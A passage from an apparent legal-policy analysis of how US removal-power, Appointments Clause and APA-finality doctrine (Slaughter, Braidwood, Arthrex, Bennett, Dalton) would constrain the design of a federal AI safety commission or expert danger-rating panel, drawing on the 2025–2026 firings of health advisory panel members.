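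None of this helps an official whose protection is itself unconstitutional, so the Fed needed an exemption from *Slaughter*. Roberts based it on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25. Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. Roberts conceded that the Fed is far more powerful than either bank was, but he thought it enough that the Fed follows the same principle, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

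Thomas objected in dissent that the early banks had no governmental power and did not regulate other banks. He wrote that the Fed's designers were copying the German central bank. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The tension is real because the modern Fed writes rules for banks and fines those that break them, much as the FTC does with other companies. Kavanaugh openly gave a practical reason, writing that he would not risk destabilizing the economy to think further about the question.

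### Could an AI commission claim the Fed's exception?

An AI commission's best argument would start from the Court's reasons for protecting the Fed. Roberts wrote that governments often favor short-term gains over long-term growth, and that the appearance of independence matters as well as the fact. Both points apply to safety limits, since a president would be tempted to grant exceptions to them. Roberts also wrote that the tradition of central banking need not stay "trapped in amber." The commission's lawyers would say that if the principle can extend from an eighteenth-century bank to the modern Fed, it can extend to another field where political interference does lasting damage. Sotomayor made the point more generally when she asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy.

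The main objection is that the founders left no comparable tradition, since the First Congress did not license dangerous technologies through an independent body. The Congressional Research Service reads the two decisions together as suggesting that the Court may look for founding-era analogues before it allows another exception. A commission's lawyers might cite the early Mint Board, which oversaw the testing of the new nation's coins and included the chief justice. But Roberts had already addressed that example in *Slaughter*. Most of the board's members were cabinet secretaries whom the president could fire, and he thought a president could have removed even the chief justice from the board.

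Congress could not get around this by giving the job to the Fed. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could assign the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy," and limits on training AI models have almost no connection to monetary policy.

Even if all three *Slaughter* dissenters supported an AI exception, they would need two more justices. The most likely are Roberts, who wrote the footnote, and Kavanaugh, who stressed the Fed's unique role. An AI commission that relied on this exception would probably lose.

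### A five-member AI commission

Suppose Congress creates a commission that sets safety limits, licenses large training runs and fines violators. Its five members serve seven-year terms. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have technical experience. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

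This commission is executive under *Slaughter*. Its safety limits are rules with the force of law, and its licensing decisions apply a federal statute to private companies. Its fines resemble the FTC's in-house penalties, and developers may separately challenge them by claiming a right to a jury.

| Feature | Likely position after *Slaughter* | What it is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Falls | Nothing against a president willing to fire |
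| Notice and hearing before removal | Falls with the protection | Nothing, unless the president offers it |
| Seven-year terms | Survive | A maximum, because the president can end them early |
| Technical experience | Probably survives | The president's choice of replacements is narrower |
| Limit of three members per party | Perhaps survives | The president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
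| Senate confirmation | Survives | The Senate can refuse a replacement |
| Minimum attendance or special majorities for votes | Probably survive | A depleted commission cannot act |

The entry on party balance is uncertain because the Court did not rule on party limits, which restrict whom a president may appoint; *Slaughter* was about removal. But Roberts also wrote that Congress may not saddle a president with subordinates "with whom he cannot work," and a challenger could use that line against party limits.

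Suppose a developer applies to train a model above the safety limit. The commission refuses by three votes to two, and the president, who wants the model built, fires the three who voted no. The outcome then depends on clauses unrelated to the members' job security, such as the quorum rule. If two members are enough for a valid vote, the remaining two can grant the license the next day. The FTC had only two members when the Court ruled.

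If the statute requires three members to be present and only two remain, the commission cannot act, and the statute's default determines whether a training run can proceed. Under a law that forbids training without a license, the run stays blocked until the Senate confirms a new commissioner. Under a law that lets training begin unless the commission objects within 60 days, the run goes ahead. For a safety limit, this default may matter more than the length of a commissioner's term.

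The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests attendance rules and special majorities as tools that Congress still has. If our commission needed four votes to loosen a limit, and only three members could come from the president's party, the president would need at least one vote from outside it. He could look for a cooperative independent, but the Senate would have to confirm that person. A commission that needs four votes for everything will also be slow to tighten a limit when models improve, so Congress might require four votes to loosen a limit and three to tighten one.

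A court might not accept such voting rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set generally applicable procedures for agencies. But a voting rule written to frustrate one president's control is less familiar, and the president's lawyers would argue that it indirectly imposes a limit that *Slaughter* forbids Congress to impose directly.

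### Inferior officers and civil servants

The five commissioners are principal officers, the senior officials whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Inferior officers, such as the director of the commission's testing laboratory, would rank below them, followed by an ordinary staff of engineers and lawyers. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can still protect the inferior officers or the staff from dismissal.

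Under older Supreme Court cases, Congress can sometimes protect inferior officers from dismissal. In 1886 the Court let Congress protect an officer appointed by a department head, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. By 2020 the Court had narrowed this exception to the president's removal power to inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. The exception might cover a laboratory director who only ran tests, but probably not an official who decided license applications.

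*Slaughter* may have made the director's position a little easier to defend. The accounting board lost because its members had two layers of protection from dismissal. If the commissioners above the laboratory director have no protection, only one layer is left. A president could still replace the commissioners until he found some willing to dismiss the director, but they would need a cause that a court would uphold.

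The majority's reasoning suggests less protection for inferior officers. Madison's chain of dependence included the "lowest officers," and Sotomayor saw little in the opinion to limit the rule to principal officers. At oral argument, the government did not deny that its logic extended to inferior officers, and perhaps to career civil servants. Gorsuch, however, described the holding as being about principal officers. It is also unclear whether a president may directly fire an inferior officer appointed by a department head.

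Temporary orders in other removal cases offer limited guidance. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep two officials out of office while they sued: Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the civil service. The Court thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercise considerable executive power. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* it let the head of the Copyright Office keep working during her lawsuit, but said this was not a ruling on the merits.

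For ordinary staff, the civil service rules themselves pose the more immediate threat. Most federal employees have statutory protection against dismissal, but the statute exempts certain jobs that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands more positions into the exempt group, including some at independent agencies. If the government classified the commission's test engineers this way, they would lose their statutory protection even if the Constitution allowed Congress to provide it.

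## When an expert adviser becomes a federal officer

An AI law could also rely on outsiders, such as a panel of professors and engineers who keep their jobs, meet a few times a year, and rate how dangerous new models are. Congress can let almost anyone choose the panel's members if they only give advice. But if their ratings change what developers may lawfully do, the members become federal officers, so the Constitution limits who can appoint them and requires that someone above them be able to control their work.

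### Continuing office and significant authority

Under the Appointments Clause of Article II, the president nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, a court, or the head of a department appoint inferior officers. The clause does not list congressional leaders, laboratory directors or professional societies, so they cannot appoint any federal officer.

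A person is a federal officer if the law makes their post a continuing one and gives them "significant authority," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025). People who don't meet both conditions are employees or outside advisers, and the Appointments Clause does not cover them.

The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to enforce campaign finance law and let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court considered the commission's powers separately and held that members chosen this way could investigate and report, because Congress could have given those jobs to one of its own committees. They could not write rules, sue violators, or decide which candidates qualified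 for public money. If House and Senate leaders picked some members of an AI panel, the panel could test models and publish the results, but it could not set a safety limit.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) shows that producing a number can be an exercise of government power. A 1985 budget law required automatic spending cuts whenever the forecast deficit went over a ceiling. The comptroller general, who ran Congress's auditing office, calculated the cuts, and the president had to order them without changing the figures. The Court struck this down because Congress could remove the comptroller general, and an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The ruling therefore depended on whether calculating the cuts counted as executing the law. The Court held that it did, because the comptroller general had to interpret the statute and use judgment about the facts, and his answer bound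 the president. If an AI law banned the release of any model above a certain danger score, the person who calculated the score would likewise be executing the law.

*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned the in-house judges who hear cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Agency staff had appointed these judges, who took evidence and wrote initial decisions that became final if the commission chose not to review them. The Court held that the judges were officers, so an official whose decisions a superior can overrule may still be an officer. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of the judges had barred from the industry, won a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official. A developer who proved that Congress had let the wrong person appoint an AI panel could ask for a similar remedy.

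The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, tried to make the test more concrete in a 2007 opinion. Under that opinion, an officer must hold delegated government power, chiefly the power to bind private parties or the government itself, and the position must be continuing. A position is continuing if it is permanent, or if it is temporary but does not depend on one particular person and is more than incidental. A purely advisory post is not an office on this view, however influential the adviser. A scientist hired by the government to evaluate a single model would probably fail both requirements. A standing panel would meet the continuity requirement, so its status would depend on the legal effect of its ratings.

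### Rules for panels that only advise

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs purely advisory panels that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a committee needs a written charter. It must announce its meetings and generally hold them in public, although it can close them to discuss classified material or trade secrets, which an AI panel would often need to do. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to its work, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice.

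The balance rule would matter for AI because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency could not lawfully fill a committee with those people and ignore everyone else with a stake in the advice.

The act does not give advisers job security, and it generally stops applying once a committee mainly makes or carries out government decisions. If Congress made an AI panel's ratings binding, it might therefore unintentionally free the panel from the act's rules on balanced membership and open meetings. Drafters who want those rules to apply to a binding panel should write them into the panel's statute.

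### How much supervision makes an officer inferior

If panel members count as officers, a department head can appoint them only if they are "inferior" officers. Otherwise, each needs a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court defined inferior officers as people whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by officials whom the Senate has confirmed. It held that judges on a Coast Guard appeals court were inferior officers because a superior could remove them at will and a higher military court could reverse their decisions, even though nobody could use the threat of removal to influence a particular case.

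The patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) had more independence. The commerce secretary appointed them, and they could cancel a company's patent without review by any superior in the executive branch. The Court held that inferior officers cannot have that much unreviewable power. It gave the Senate-confirmed director of the patent office the power to review their decisions, and the judges kept their jobs without needing Senate confirmation themselves. That change made them properly inferior officers, although the government could still dismiss them only for cause.

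A superior can control an officer by threatening dismissal or by reviewing the officer's decisions. Under *Arthrex*, review can be enough even if the superior cannot dismiss the officer at will. Courts have not yet settled whether the power to dismiss at will would be enough without any review.

### Kennedy v. Braidwood

The closest precedent for an AI rating panel is the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of doctors and researchers who grade medical services such as cancer screening. The Department of Health and Human Services created it in 1984. It has 16 seats, and its unpaid members serve four-year terms. They review the evidence on a service, take public comments on a draft, and vote on a grade. An A means high certainty of substantial benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of moderate benefit.

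Until the Affordable Care Act passed in 2010, insurers could ignore the grades. The act required most of them to cover any service with an A or B grade "in effect," at no cost to the patient. The task force graded services as before, but its grades now created legal duties for private companies. The act also described the task force as "independent" and provided that its members and recommendations should be "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure."

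A group of individuals and small businesses sued. The lead plaintiff, Braidwood Management, runs a health and wellness center and insures about 70 employees. The government first argued that the members were not officers, comparing their grades to standards that a private organization writes and an agency then puts into its regulations. It dropped that argument on appeal. Two lower courts ruled that the members were principal officers whose appointments were invalid without Senate confirmation.

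The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 6–3 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* on June 27, 2025. By then both sides agreed that the task force's members were officers, because their grades bound insurers. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion concluded that they were inferior officers because the health secretary could control them in two ways.

The first was dismissal. A department head who appoints an officer can normally dismiss that officer at will, and no statute prevented it here. The secretary also had time to use this power, because insurers do not have to cover a newly graded service until after an interval that the secretary sets, which must be at least a year. Kavanaugh said that a secretary who disliked a grade could use that time to ask the panel to reconsider, replace the members who refused, and ask the new members to withdraw the grade.

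The second was direct review. Other statutes put the Public Health Service, which includes the task force, under the secretary's supervision. Insurers must cover only services whose grade is "in effect," so the secretary could order during the interval that a grade not take effect. He could also issue a regulation requiring his approval before any grade took effect. It was enough that he could review any grade, even if he did not review them all.

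Braidwood also objected that the secretary could not force the panel to award an A or B. Kavanaugh thought the secretary probably could in some cases, by replacing members, but said it made no difference. When the panel does not award an A or B, the government regulates nobody, because insurers can choose whether to cover the service. The Court had never required that a superior be able to compel a subordinate to act against private parties.

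Another problem was that no single statute required the secretary to appoint the members. A 1999 law required the director of a research agency inside the department to "convene" the panel, but a director at that level cannot constitutionally appoint officers. The majority read "convene" to include appointing, and concluded that a 1966 reorganization plan, which Congress ratified in 1984, transferred the director's power to the secretary. The secretary had begun appointing members himself in June 2023, during the lawsuit.

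### The word "independent"

Braidwood argued that people a politician can fire are not independent, so the act must have protected them from dismissal. The Supreme Court answered that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to take away a superior's power to dismiss. It had already held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that calling an agency independent does not protect its leader from dismissal.

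In Kavanaugh's view, "independent" mainly meant that members should not act as agents of the universities, hospitals and medical associations they came from. He also pointed to the phrase "to the extent practicable," which would make little sense if Congress had wanted to rule out all political influence. At most, he wrote, members could form their own judgment when they first drew up a recommendation, and the secretary could still block it afterward. The majority added that if the wording was ambiguous, it would choose the reading that kept the appointments constitutional.

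This last step made it almost impossible for the panel to rely on the word "independent" for protection. If the word had meant free from the secretary's control, the members would have been principal officers and their appointments would have been void. If a department head appointed the members of an AI panel, a court would face the same choice, and it would probably also choose the reading that gave the department head control.

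Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, dissented. He would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Congress had given the secretary the power to appoint at all, but if he had to answer, he would have said it had not. Nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate is the default for every officer, and he thought Congress must depart from it expressly. He read "convene" to mean calling a meeting, and he thought the majority's reading of the 1966 plan left the research agency's director an "empty husk" whose powers all belonged to someone else. He also wrote that the majority had turned an independent body that reported to the president into one the secretary controlled.

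Thomas has a point about the statutes, since the majority had to combine two laws from different decades to reach an answer that Congress could have stated in one sentence. The Congressional Research Service notes some tension between the majority's reading and the usual rule that a specific provision overrides a general one. An AI statute can avoid this argument by stating which official appoints the panel, which can dismiss its members, and which reviews its ratings.

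### What happened to the health panel

Before the lawsuit, the department had generally treated the task force as independent, and the Congressional Research Service found no public report of a member ever being removed. Within weeks of the ruling, the department postponed a meeting planned for July 10, 2025. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting.

On May 11, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the panel's chair, John Wong, and vice chair, Esa Davis. He told them by letter that the decision was unrelated to their performance (HealthDay, *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force*, 2026). He wrote that he wanted to avoid "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions," but did not explain the risk. By then half the seats were empty and the panel had not met for more than a year (Luhby, *RFK Jr. terminates heads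 of preventive services task force amid overhaul*, 2026). In September Kennedy named eight new members (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health*, 2026).

Wong and a former chair, Michael Silverstein, also said that the administration had stopped the panel from publishing a recommendation for self-testing for cervical cancer. If they are right, this was more serious than a veto, because a secretary who blocks a published grade has to overrule the experts in public, but outsiders cannot tell there was a disagreement if the grade never appears.

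*Braidwood* removed any serious doubt that Kennedy could lawfully fire every member of the task force, but none of this proves that the ruling caused the dismissals. He had already fired every member of another panel, the vaccine advisory committee, before the Court ruled.

### The vaccine committee and the 2026 lawsuit

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and its recommendations lead to duties for insurers. The committee is still advisory because, under a regulation, a recommendation takes effect for insurance purposes only when the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts it. It therefore remains subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which Congress has expressly exempted the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force.

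On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee, and two days later he began naming replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups soon sued over his vaccine policies, and later added a claim that the new committee was not fairly balanced. The trial judge, Brian Murphy, asked whether *Braidwood* meant the committee was no longer advisory. The groups said it did not, because the CDC director still had to adopt each recommendation.

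On March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that the groups would probably win. He found that at most six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading of their records. Kennedy's selection process had taken less than four months, compared with the usual two years or so. Murphy suspended 13 appointments and all of the new committee's votes. He also suspended a January memo in which the CDC, without consulting the committee, had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

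The court's order left the committee without enough members to meet. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that an appointment to an advisory committee harms nobody, because only the CDC director's later decision has legal effect. They warned of "judicial credentialing" of advisers across the government. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported that Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children.

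The appeals court heard the case on October 6, and one judge said he could not tell what authority Murphy's order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* (Malone and Malone) gives a partisan but detailed account of the hearing; Robert Malone is one of the 13 suspended members. It says Chief Judge David Barron pointed out that the statute Murphy cited lets a court postpone an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Later that month, the appeal was still pending, the department was seeking new nominees, and the committee had not met since December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* (tdefender, 2026).

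For now, the advisory committee has more protection from the courts than the task force, which has binding power. Murphy could examine whether the committee's membership was balanced, but no balance requirement applies to the task force. The committee's protection is still weak. Murphy did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, and the appeals court may decide that outside groups cannot challenge appointments to an advisory committee. The medical groups' win has so far left the committee unable to give advice.

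### O'Connell's criticism and the reply

Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, worried that the lower courts' reasoning would stop the government from using any independent expert committee to make binding recommendations. The Supreme Court avoided that result, but she argues in The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* that it did so by undermining the experts' independence. To keep the members in office, the majority had to find that a politician could control them. A secretary can now reject the panel's recommendations, fire its members and choose poorly qualified replacements, and the Senate has no say.

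The majority replies that review need not dictate what the experts find. In many agencies, an in-house judge already hears the evidence and reaches an initial decision without direction from above, and the agency head can then change the outcome. Quoting *Arthrex*, Kavanaugh described an "impartial decision by a panel of experts" followed by a "transparent decision for which a politically accountable officer must take responsibility." An AI panel could likewise report that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. The commerce secretary could leave that finding in place and still allow the model's release, but would have to defend that choice.

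This argument justifies review much better than it justifies dismissal at will. The majority allowed a secretary to overrule the panel, but it also described how he could replace members until the panel changed its answer. The public would then see a new expert finding instead of a political decision to ignore the old one. O'Connell's criticism is therefore right about this panel, but the Constitution does not necessarily require the same weakness in every panel. The patent judges in *Arthrex* kept their protection from dismissal because a superior could review their decisions.

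Congress could try to copy that arrangement for AI by protecting panel members from dismissal and giving the secretary a veto. But *Slaughter* has made that protection riskier, especially for members who do more than measure models.

### A danger rating that triggers a ban

Suppose Congress creates a panel of nine outside experts who rate frontier models from 1 to 5, and forbids anyone to release a model rated 5. The members serve four-year terms and keep their university jobs. They are officers, because they hold continuing seats and their rating changes what a developer may do. Working part time without pay would not change this, since the health panel's members are officers even though they are unpaid volunteers.

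Their status then depends on what stands between the rating and the ban.

| Effect of a rating of 5 | Members' likely status | Who can appoint them | Federal Advisory Committee Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban unless the commerce secretary adopts the rating | Advisers | Almost anyone Congress chooses | Applies, unless Congress exempts the panel |
| A ban, unless the secretary blocks it first | Inferior officers | The secretary, if Congress says so | Probably does not apply |
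| A ban that no superior can review | Principal officers | The president, with Senate confirmation | Probably does not apply |

The middle design follows *Braidwood*. The commerce secretary would have to appoint the panel, because the head of CAISI is not the head of a department. If a court found that the wrong official had made the appointments, the secretary might be able to fix the problem by reappointing the members, as happened in *Edmond* and *Braidwood*. But a developer could meanwhile challenge any ban based on the earlier ratings.

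With the last design, a court might give the secretary a power of review that Congress had left out, as the Supreme Court did in *Arthrex*, rather than insist on Senate confirmation. The panel would then be under political control after all. If Congress prefers Senate-confirmed members with the final word inside the executive branch, it should provide for them explicitly and accept that the president can probably fire them.

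Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for health insurance. The secretary had at least a year to block a medical grade, and in that time some patients had to pay for a test. If an AI rating did not take effect for a year, the developer could release the model in the meantime, and if it published the model's weights, nobody could take them back. A ban that took effect immediately and was reviewed afterward would prevent this, but it would depart from the facts of *Braidwood*, where the secretary could act before anyone had to obey.

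It might be safer for the statute itself to forbid release for a short period, say 45 days, after a developer submits a model. The panel would rate the model in the first 30 days, and the secretary would have the remaining 15 to block a rating of 5. During the wait, the developer's duty would come from Congress, so the panel would not bind anyone before the secretary could step in. No court has ruled on a scheme like this, but *Braidwood* depended on whether the secretary had a real opportunity to review, and 15 days could be enough if the secretary's staff saw the test results when the panel did.

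The law's default also affects how much control the secretary needs over the panel. If developers may release a model unless the panel gives it a 5, a lower rating or no rating restricts no one, so under Kavanaugh's reasoning the secretary would not need the power to order a 5. If the law instead bans every frontier model until the panel clears it, a refusal keeps the model off the market. The secretary would then need the power to overrule refusals, or the members would start to look like principal officers.

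Either way, the statute should require the panel to publish its rating and reasons, apart from classified details and trade secrets, before the secretary decides. It should also require the secretary to explain in writing why a rating was blocked. The secretary would still make the final decision, so these rules should not endanger the members' status as inferior officers. Publication would also make it harder to suppress a finding, as the health panel's former leaders say happened to theirs.

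These rules would not stop a secretary who wanted no bans from leaving seats empty until the panel could not vote. Congress could let members stay on until their successors arrive, but a secretary who can dismiss them at will could still empty the seats. A firmer remedy would be for the government's own testing staff to make the rating whenever the panel lacks a quorum, and for the secretary to formally adopt or reject it.

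## How courts tell a binding decision from advice

A developer that thinks a panel has overrated its model's danger can ask a court to throw out the rating, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how judges review them. The developer generally has to wait for "final agency action" first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026), Congress must also wait for final agency action before using the Congressional Review Act, its special procedure for reviewing agency rules.

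### The Bennett test

The modern definition of finality comes from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). To be final, an agency action must complete the agency's decision-making, which rules out drafts and interim steps, and it must also settle someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In earlier cases, courts had considered an action's immediate practical effect on a business. The Court presented the new test as a synthesis of those cases, the Congressional Research Service notes, but in practice the test replaced them.

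*Bennett* was a dispute over irrigation water from the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals in Oregon and California run by the federal Bureau of Reclamation. A federal agency whose plans may harm an endangered species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which writes a "biological opinion." In its opinion on Klamath, the Service concluded that running the project as usual would probably jeopardize two species of fish, and it proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and two ranch operators, who expected to lose water, sued the Service but not the Bureau.

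The government replied that the Service had only given advice, which was formally true because a regulation left the Bureau to decide whether and how to proceed. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, still found that the opinion had a "powerful coercive effect". The Service had attached a statement of the conditions under which the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish. If the Bureau broke those conditions, it would lose that permission, and the Endangered Species Act punishes knowing violations with fines and criminal penalties. The opinion had therefore changed what the Bureau could legally do.

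An AI panel's conclusion could become binding in the same way. Suppose the commerce secretary decides whether a model may be released, but a developer is immune from prosecution only if it adopts the safeguards the panel recommends. A court would probably treat the recommendation as final even if Congress called the panel advisory.

Challengers can sometimes sue before the last official in the chain has acted. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), an appeals court let insecticide manufacturers challenge a biological opinion before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had acted on it. In 2016 the Supreme Court applied *Bennett* to the Army Corps of Engineers, which tells landowners whether their property contains waters that the Clean Water Act protects. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, an owner who is told there are none is safe from prosecution for five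 years, and an owner who disputes the Corps's answer can go to court without first breaking the law and waiting for charges. An official finding that a model falls below a safety limit would have similar force if it shielded the developer from penalties.

A letter can fail the test because the agency has not finished deciding. Southwest Airlines sued over a Transportation Department letter about competition at a Dallas airport. Judge Srinivasan (2016) dismissed the case because the department was still running a proceeding to decide the same issues. If a panel warned a developer halfway through an evaluation, the developer probably could not sue over the warning until the panel finished the evaluation.

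Courts still apply the two conditions. A federal appeals court used them in an asylum case in January 2026, the Yale Journal on Regulation reports. But the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about how early in a process an action can be final. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review* reports that the Air Force applied to renew a permit for disposing of unexploded ordnance on a beach in Guam. A divided appeals court held that the Air Force's decision to apply was already final. If the justices uphold that ruling, opponents could challenge some government projects before a regulator has ruled on them.

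### Reports to the president

The APA helps challengers much less when the advice goes to the president. Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census and objected to how the commerce secretary had assigned 922,819 overseas military personnel to states. Justice O'Connor held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the secretary's report was not final, because the president could tell the secretary to revise it, and only his own statement to Congress entitled a state to its seats. Massachusetts also could not use the APA against the president, because he is not an "agency" under the act. Courts could still hear a claim that he had violated the Constitution.

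Two years later the Court applied this reasoning to a commission that Congress had designed to tie the president's hands. Members of Congress tend to fight the closure of military bases in their own districts, even when they agree that the country has too many. A 1990 law dealt with this as follows:

1. The defense secretary set criteria, after public comment, and recommended bases to close.
2. A commission of eight people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, held hearings and sent the president its own list.
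3. The president had two weeks to approve or reject the entire list. If he rejected it, the commission had about a month to write another. If he rejected that one too, no bases closed under the law that year.
4. If he approved a list, Congress had up to 45 days to pass a resolution blocking it. Otherwise the defense secretary had to close every base the commission had listed for closure.

In 1991 the commission listed 82 bases to close or reorganize, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. President Bush approved the list, and the House voted 364 to 60 against blocking it. Opponents of the shipyard's closure sued, alleging that the commission had used improper criteria and met the Navy behind closed doors. They argued that the commission had made the real decision, since the president could not change any entry on the list.

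In *Dalton v. Specter*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (1994) rejected a challenge to a commission's report on which military bases to close. No base closed without the president's approval, so the report had no direct consequences of its own. Courts could not review the approval either, because the law put no limits on the president's reasons. He could even approve a list that the commission had drawn up improperly. Justice Souter, writing for four justices who would not have decided whether the report was final, agreed that the president could reject the list "for a good reason, a bad reason, or no reason." In a report for Congress, Watson concluded that courts would probably let closures proceed even if the department, the commission or the president had broken the law's requirements.

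This procedure gives advice considerable weight even though it has no legal force. A president who wanted to save one ally's base had to give up all the closures. A commission on AI could likewise send the president a single package of safety limits covering hacking, biological weapons and other dangers, and he could not remove one limit to please a favored developer. Because the commission's advice would not be binding, its members might also have a better claim to protection from dismissal after *Slaughter*, although a court could object that they were controlling the president's choices.

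The design has two weaknesses for AI. First, a president who wants no limits can reject every package, so the outcome again depends on the law's default. If existing limits stayed in force until he approved a new package, he would have to accept the commission's tighter limits to get the looser ones he wanted. Second, that trade requires a package with several parts, so it wouldn't work for a single compute threshold.

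The loss of judicial review is more serious. The commission could ignore its own statute, and nobody could use the APA to stop it. Congress could avoid this by sending the package to the commerce secretary, whose decisions count as agency action. The secretary would be easier to lobby than the president, but would have to defend the choice in court.

### Guidance and rules

An agency can also publish a number and call it guidance. Agencies must usually take public comments on legislative rules, which have the force of law, but not on interpretive rules, which explain existing law, or policy statements, which explain how an agency plans to use its discretion. In the D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), then-Judge Kavanaugh acknowledged that sorting documents into these categories was "quite difficult and confused." The court reached opposite results in that case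 and an earlier one, though both involved a number in an EPA guidance document.

In the mining case, EPA recommended that states issuing permits keep the electrical conductivity of Appalachian streams, a sign of dissolved salts, at or below 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimeter. Two states and the coal industry said EPA would block any permit that ignored the figure. The court considered how EPA had described the document and applied it so far, but gave the most weight to its legal effect. EPA conceded that states were "free to ignore" the guidance. It could not punish a company for exceeding the figure, or cite the guidance to defend a permit denial. A company refused a permit could then sue, and EPA would have to justify the number as though it had never issued the guidance.

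The other case concerned PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. A company could propose its own cleanup method if it showed that the risk was not unreasonable. Under EPA's guidance, the company could calculate the risk using a "total toxicity factor" of 4.0, or it could calculate cancer and other risks separately and account for a list of specified harms. Judge Ginsburg (2002), in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the guidance was a legislative rule and that EPA should have taken comments first. The guidance was binding, despite a provision for unusual cases, because applicants had to choose one of the two methods and EPA had committed itself to accepting the 4.0 figure.

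EPA also argued that the document was not final because the agency was still studying PCBs and expected to revise the figure. Ginsburg answered that, by this reasoning, a rule that needs regular updating as science advances could never be final. A threshold for frontier models is that sort of rule. If a body applies its latest figure to developers, calling the figure provisional will not stop them from challenging it in court.

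Suppose CAISI recommends that no developer release a model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, and a separate licensing office reads the recommendation. If the office weighs other evidence and sometimes licenses a model that scored 70, the limit of 60 is probably guidance. If the office refuses every model above 60 and approves every model below it without hearing arguments, the limit is a rule, and a developer can challenge it in court because nobody took public comments on it.

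The two decisions are not fully consistent. Ginsburg quoted a law professor, Robert Anthony, who thought a document could bind people in practice if they reasonably expected to suffer for ignoring it. Kavanaugh accepted that companies might comply because "the writing is on the wall" but held that such pressure was not enough. *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* (Hylas, 2017) argues that the second *Bennett* condition effectively prevents courts from reviewing guidance until an agency enforces it. Courts might therefore never review a recommended AI limit, because a developer that also needs government contracts and export licenses may quietly follow it and so never receive a refusal that it could challenge.

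### Decisions by treaty bodies

An international body might set the limit instead. The closest US precedent involves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its member countries agreed to stop producing and using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" approved at their later meetings. In 2004 they approved 8,942 metric tons for the United States, of which 7,659 could be new production. They also decided that countries should take existing stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing the full amount of new production without subtracting enough of the stockpile.

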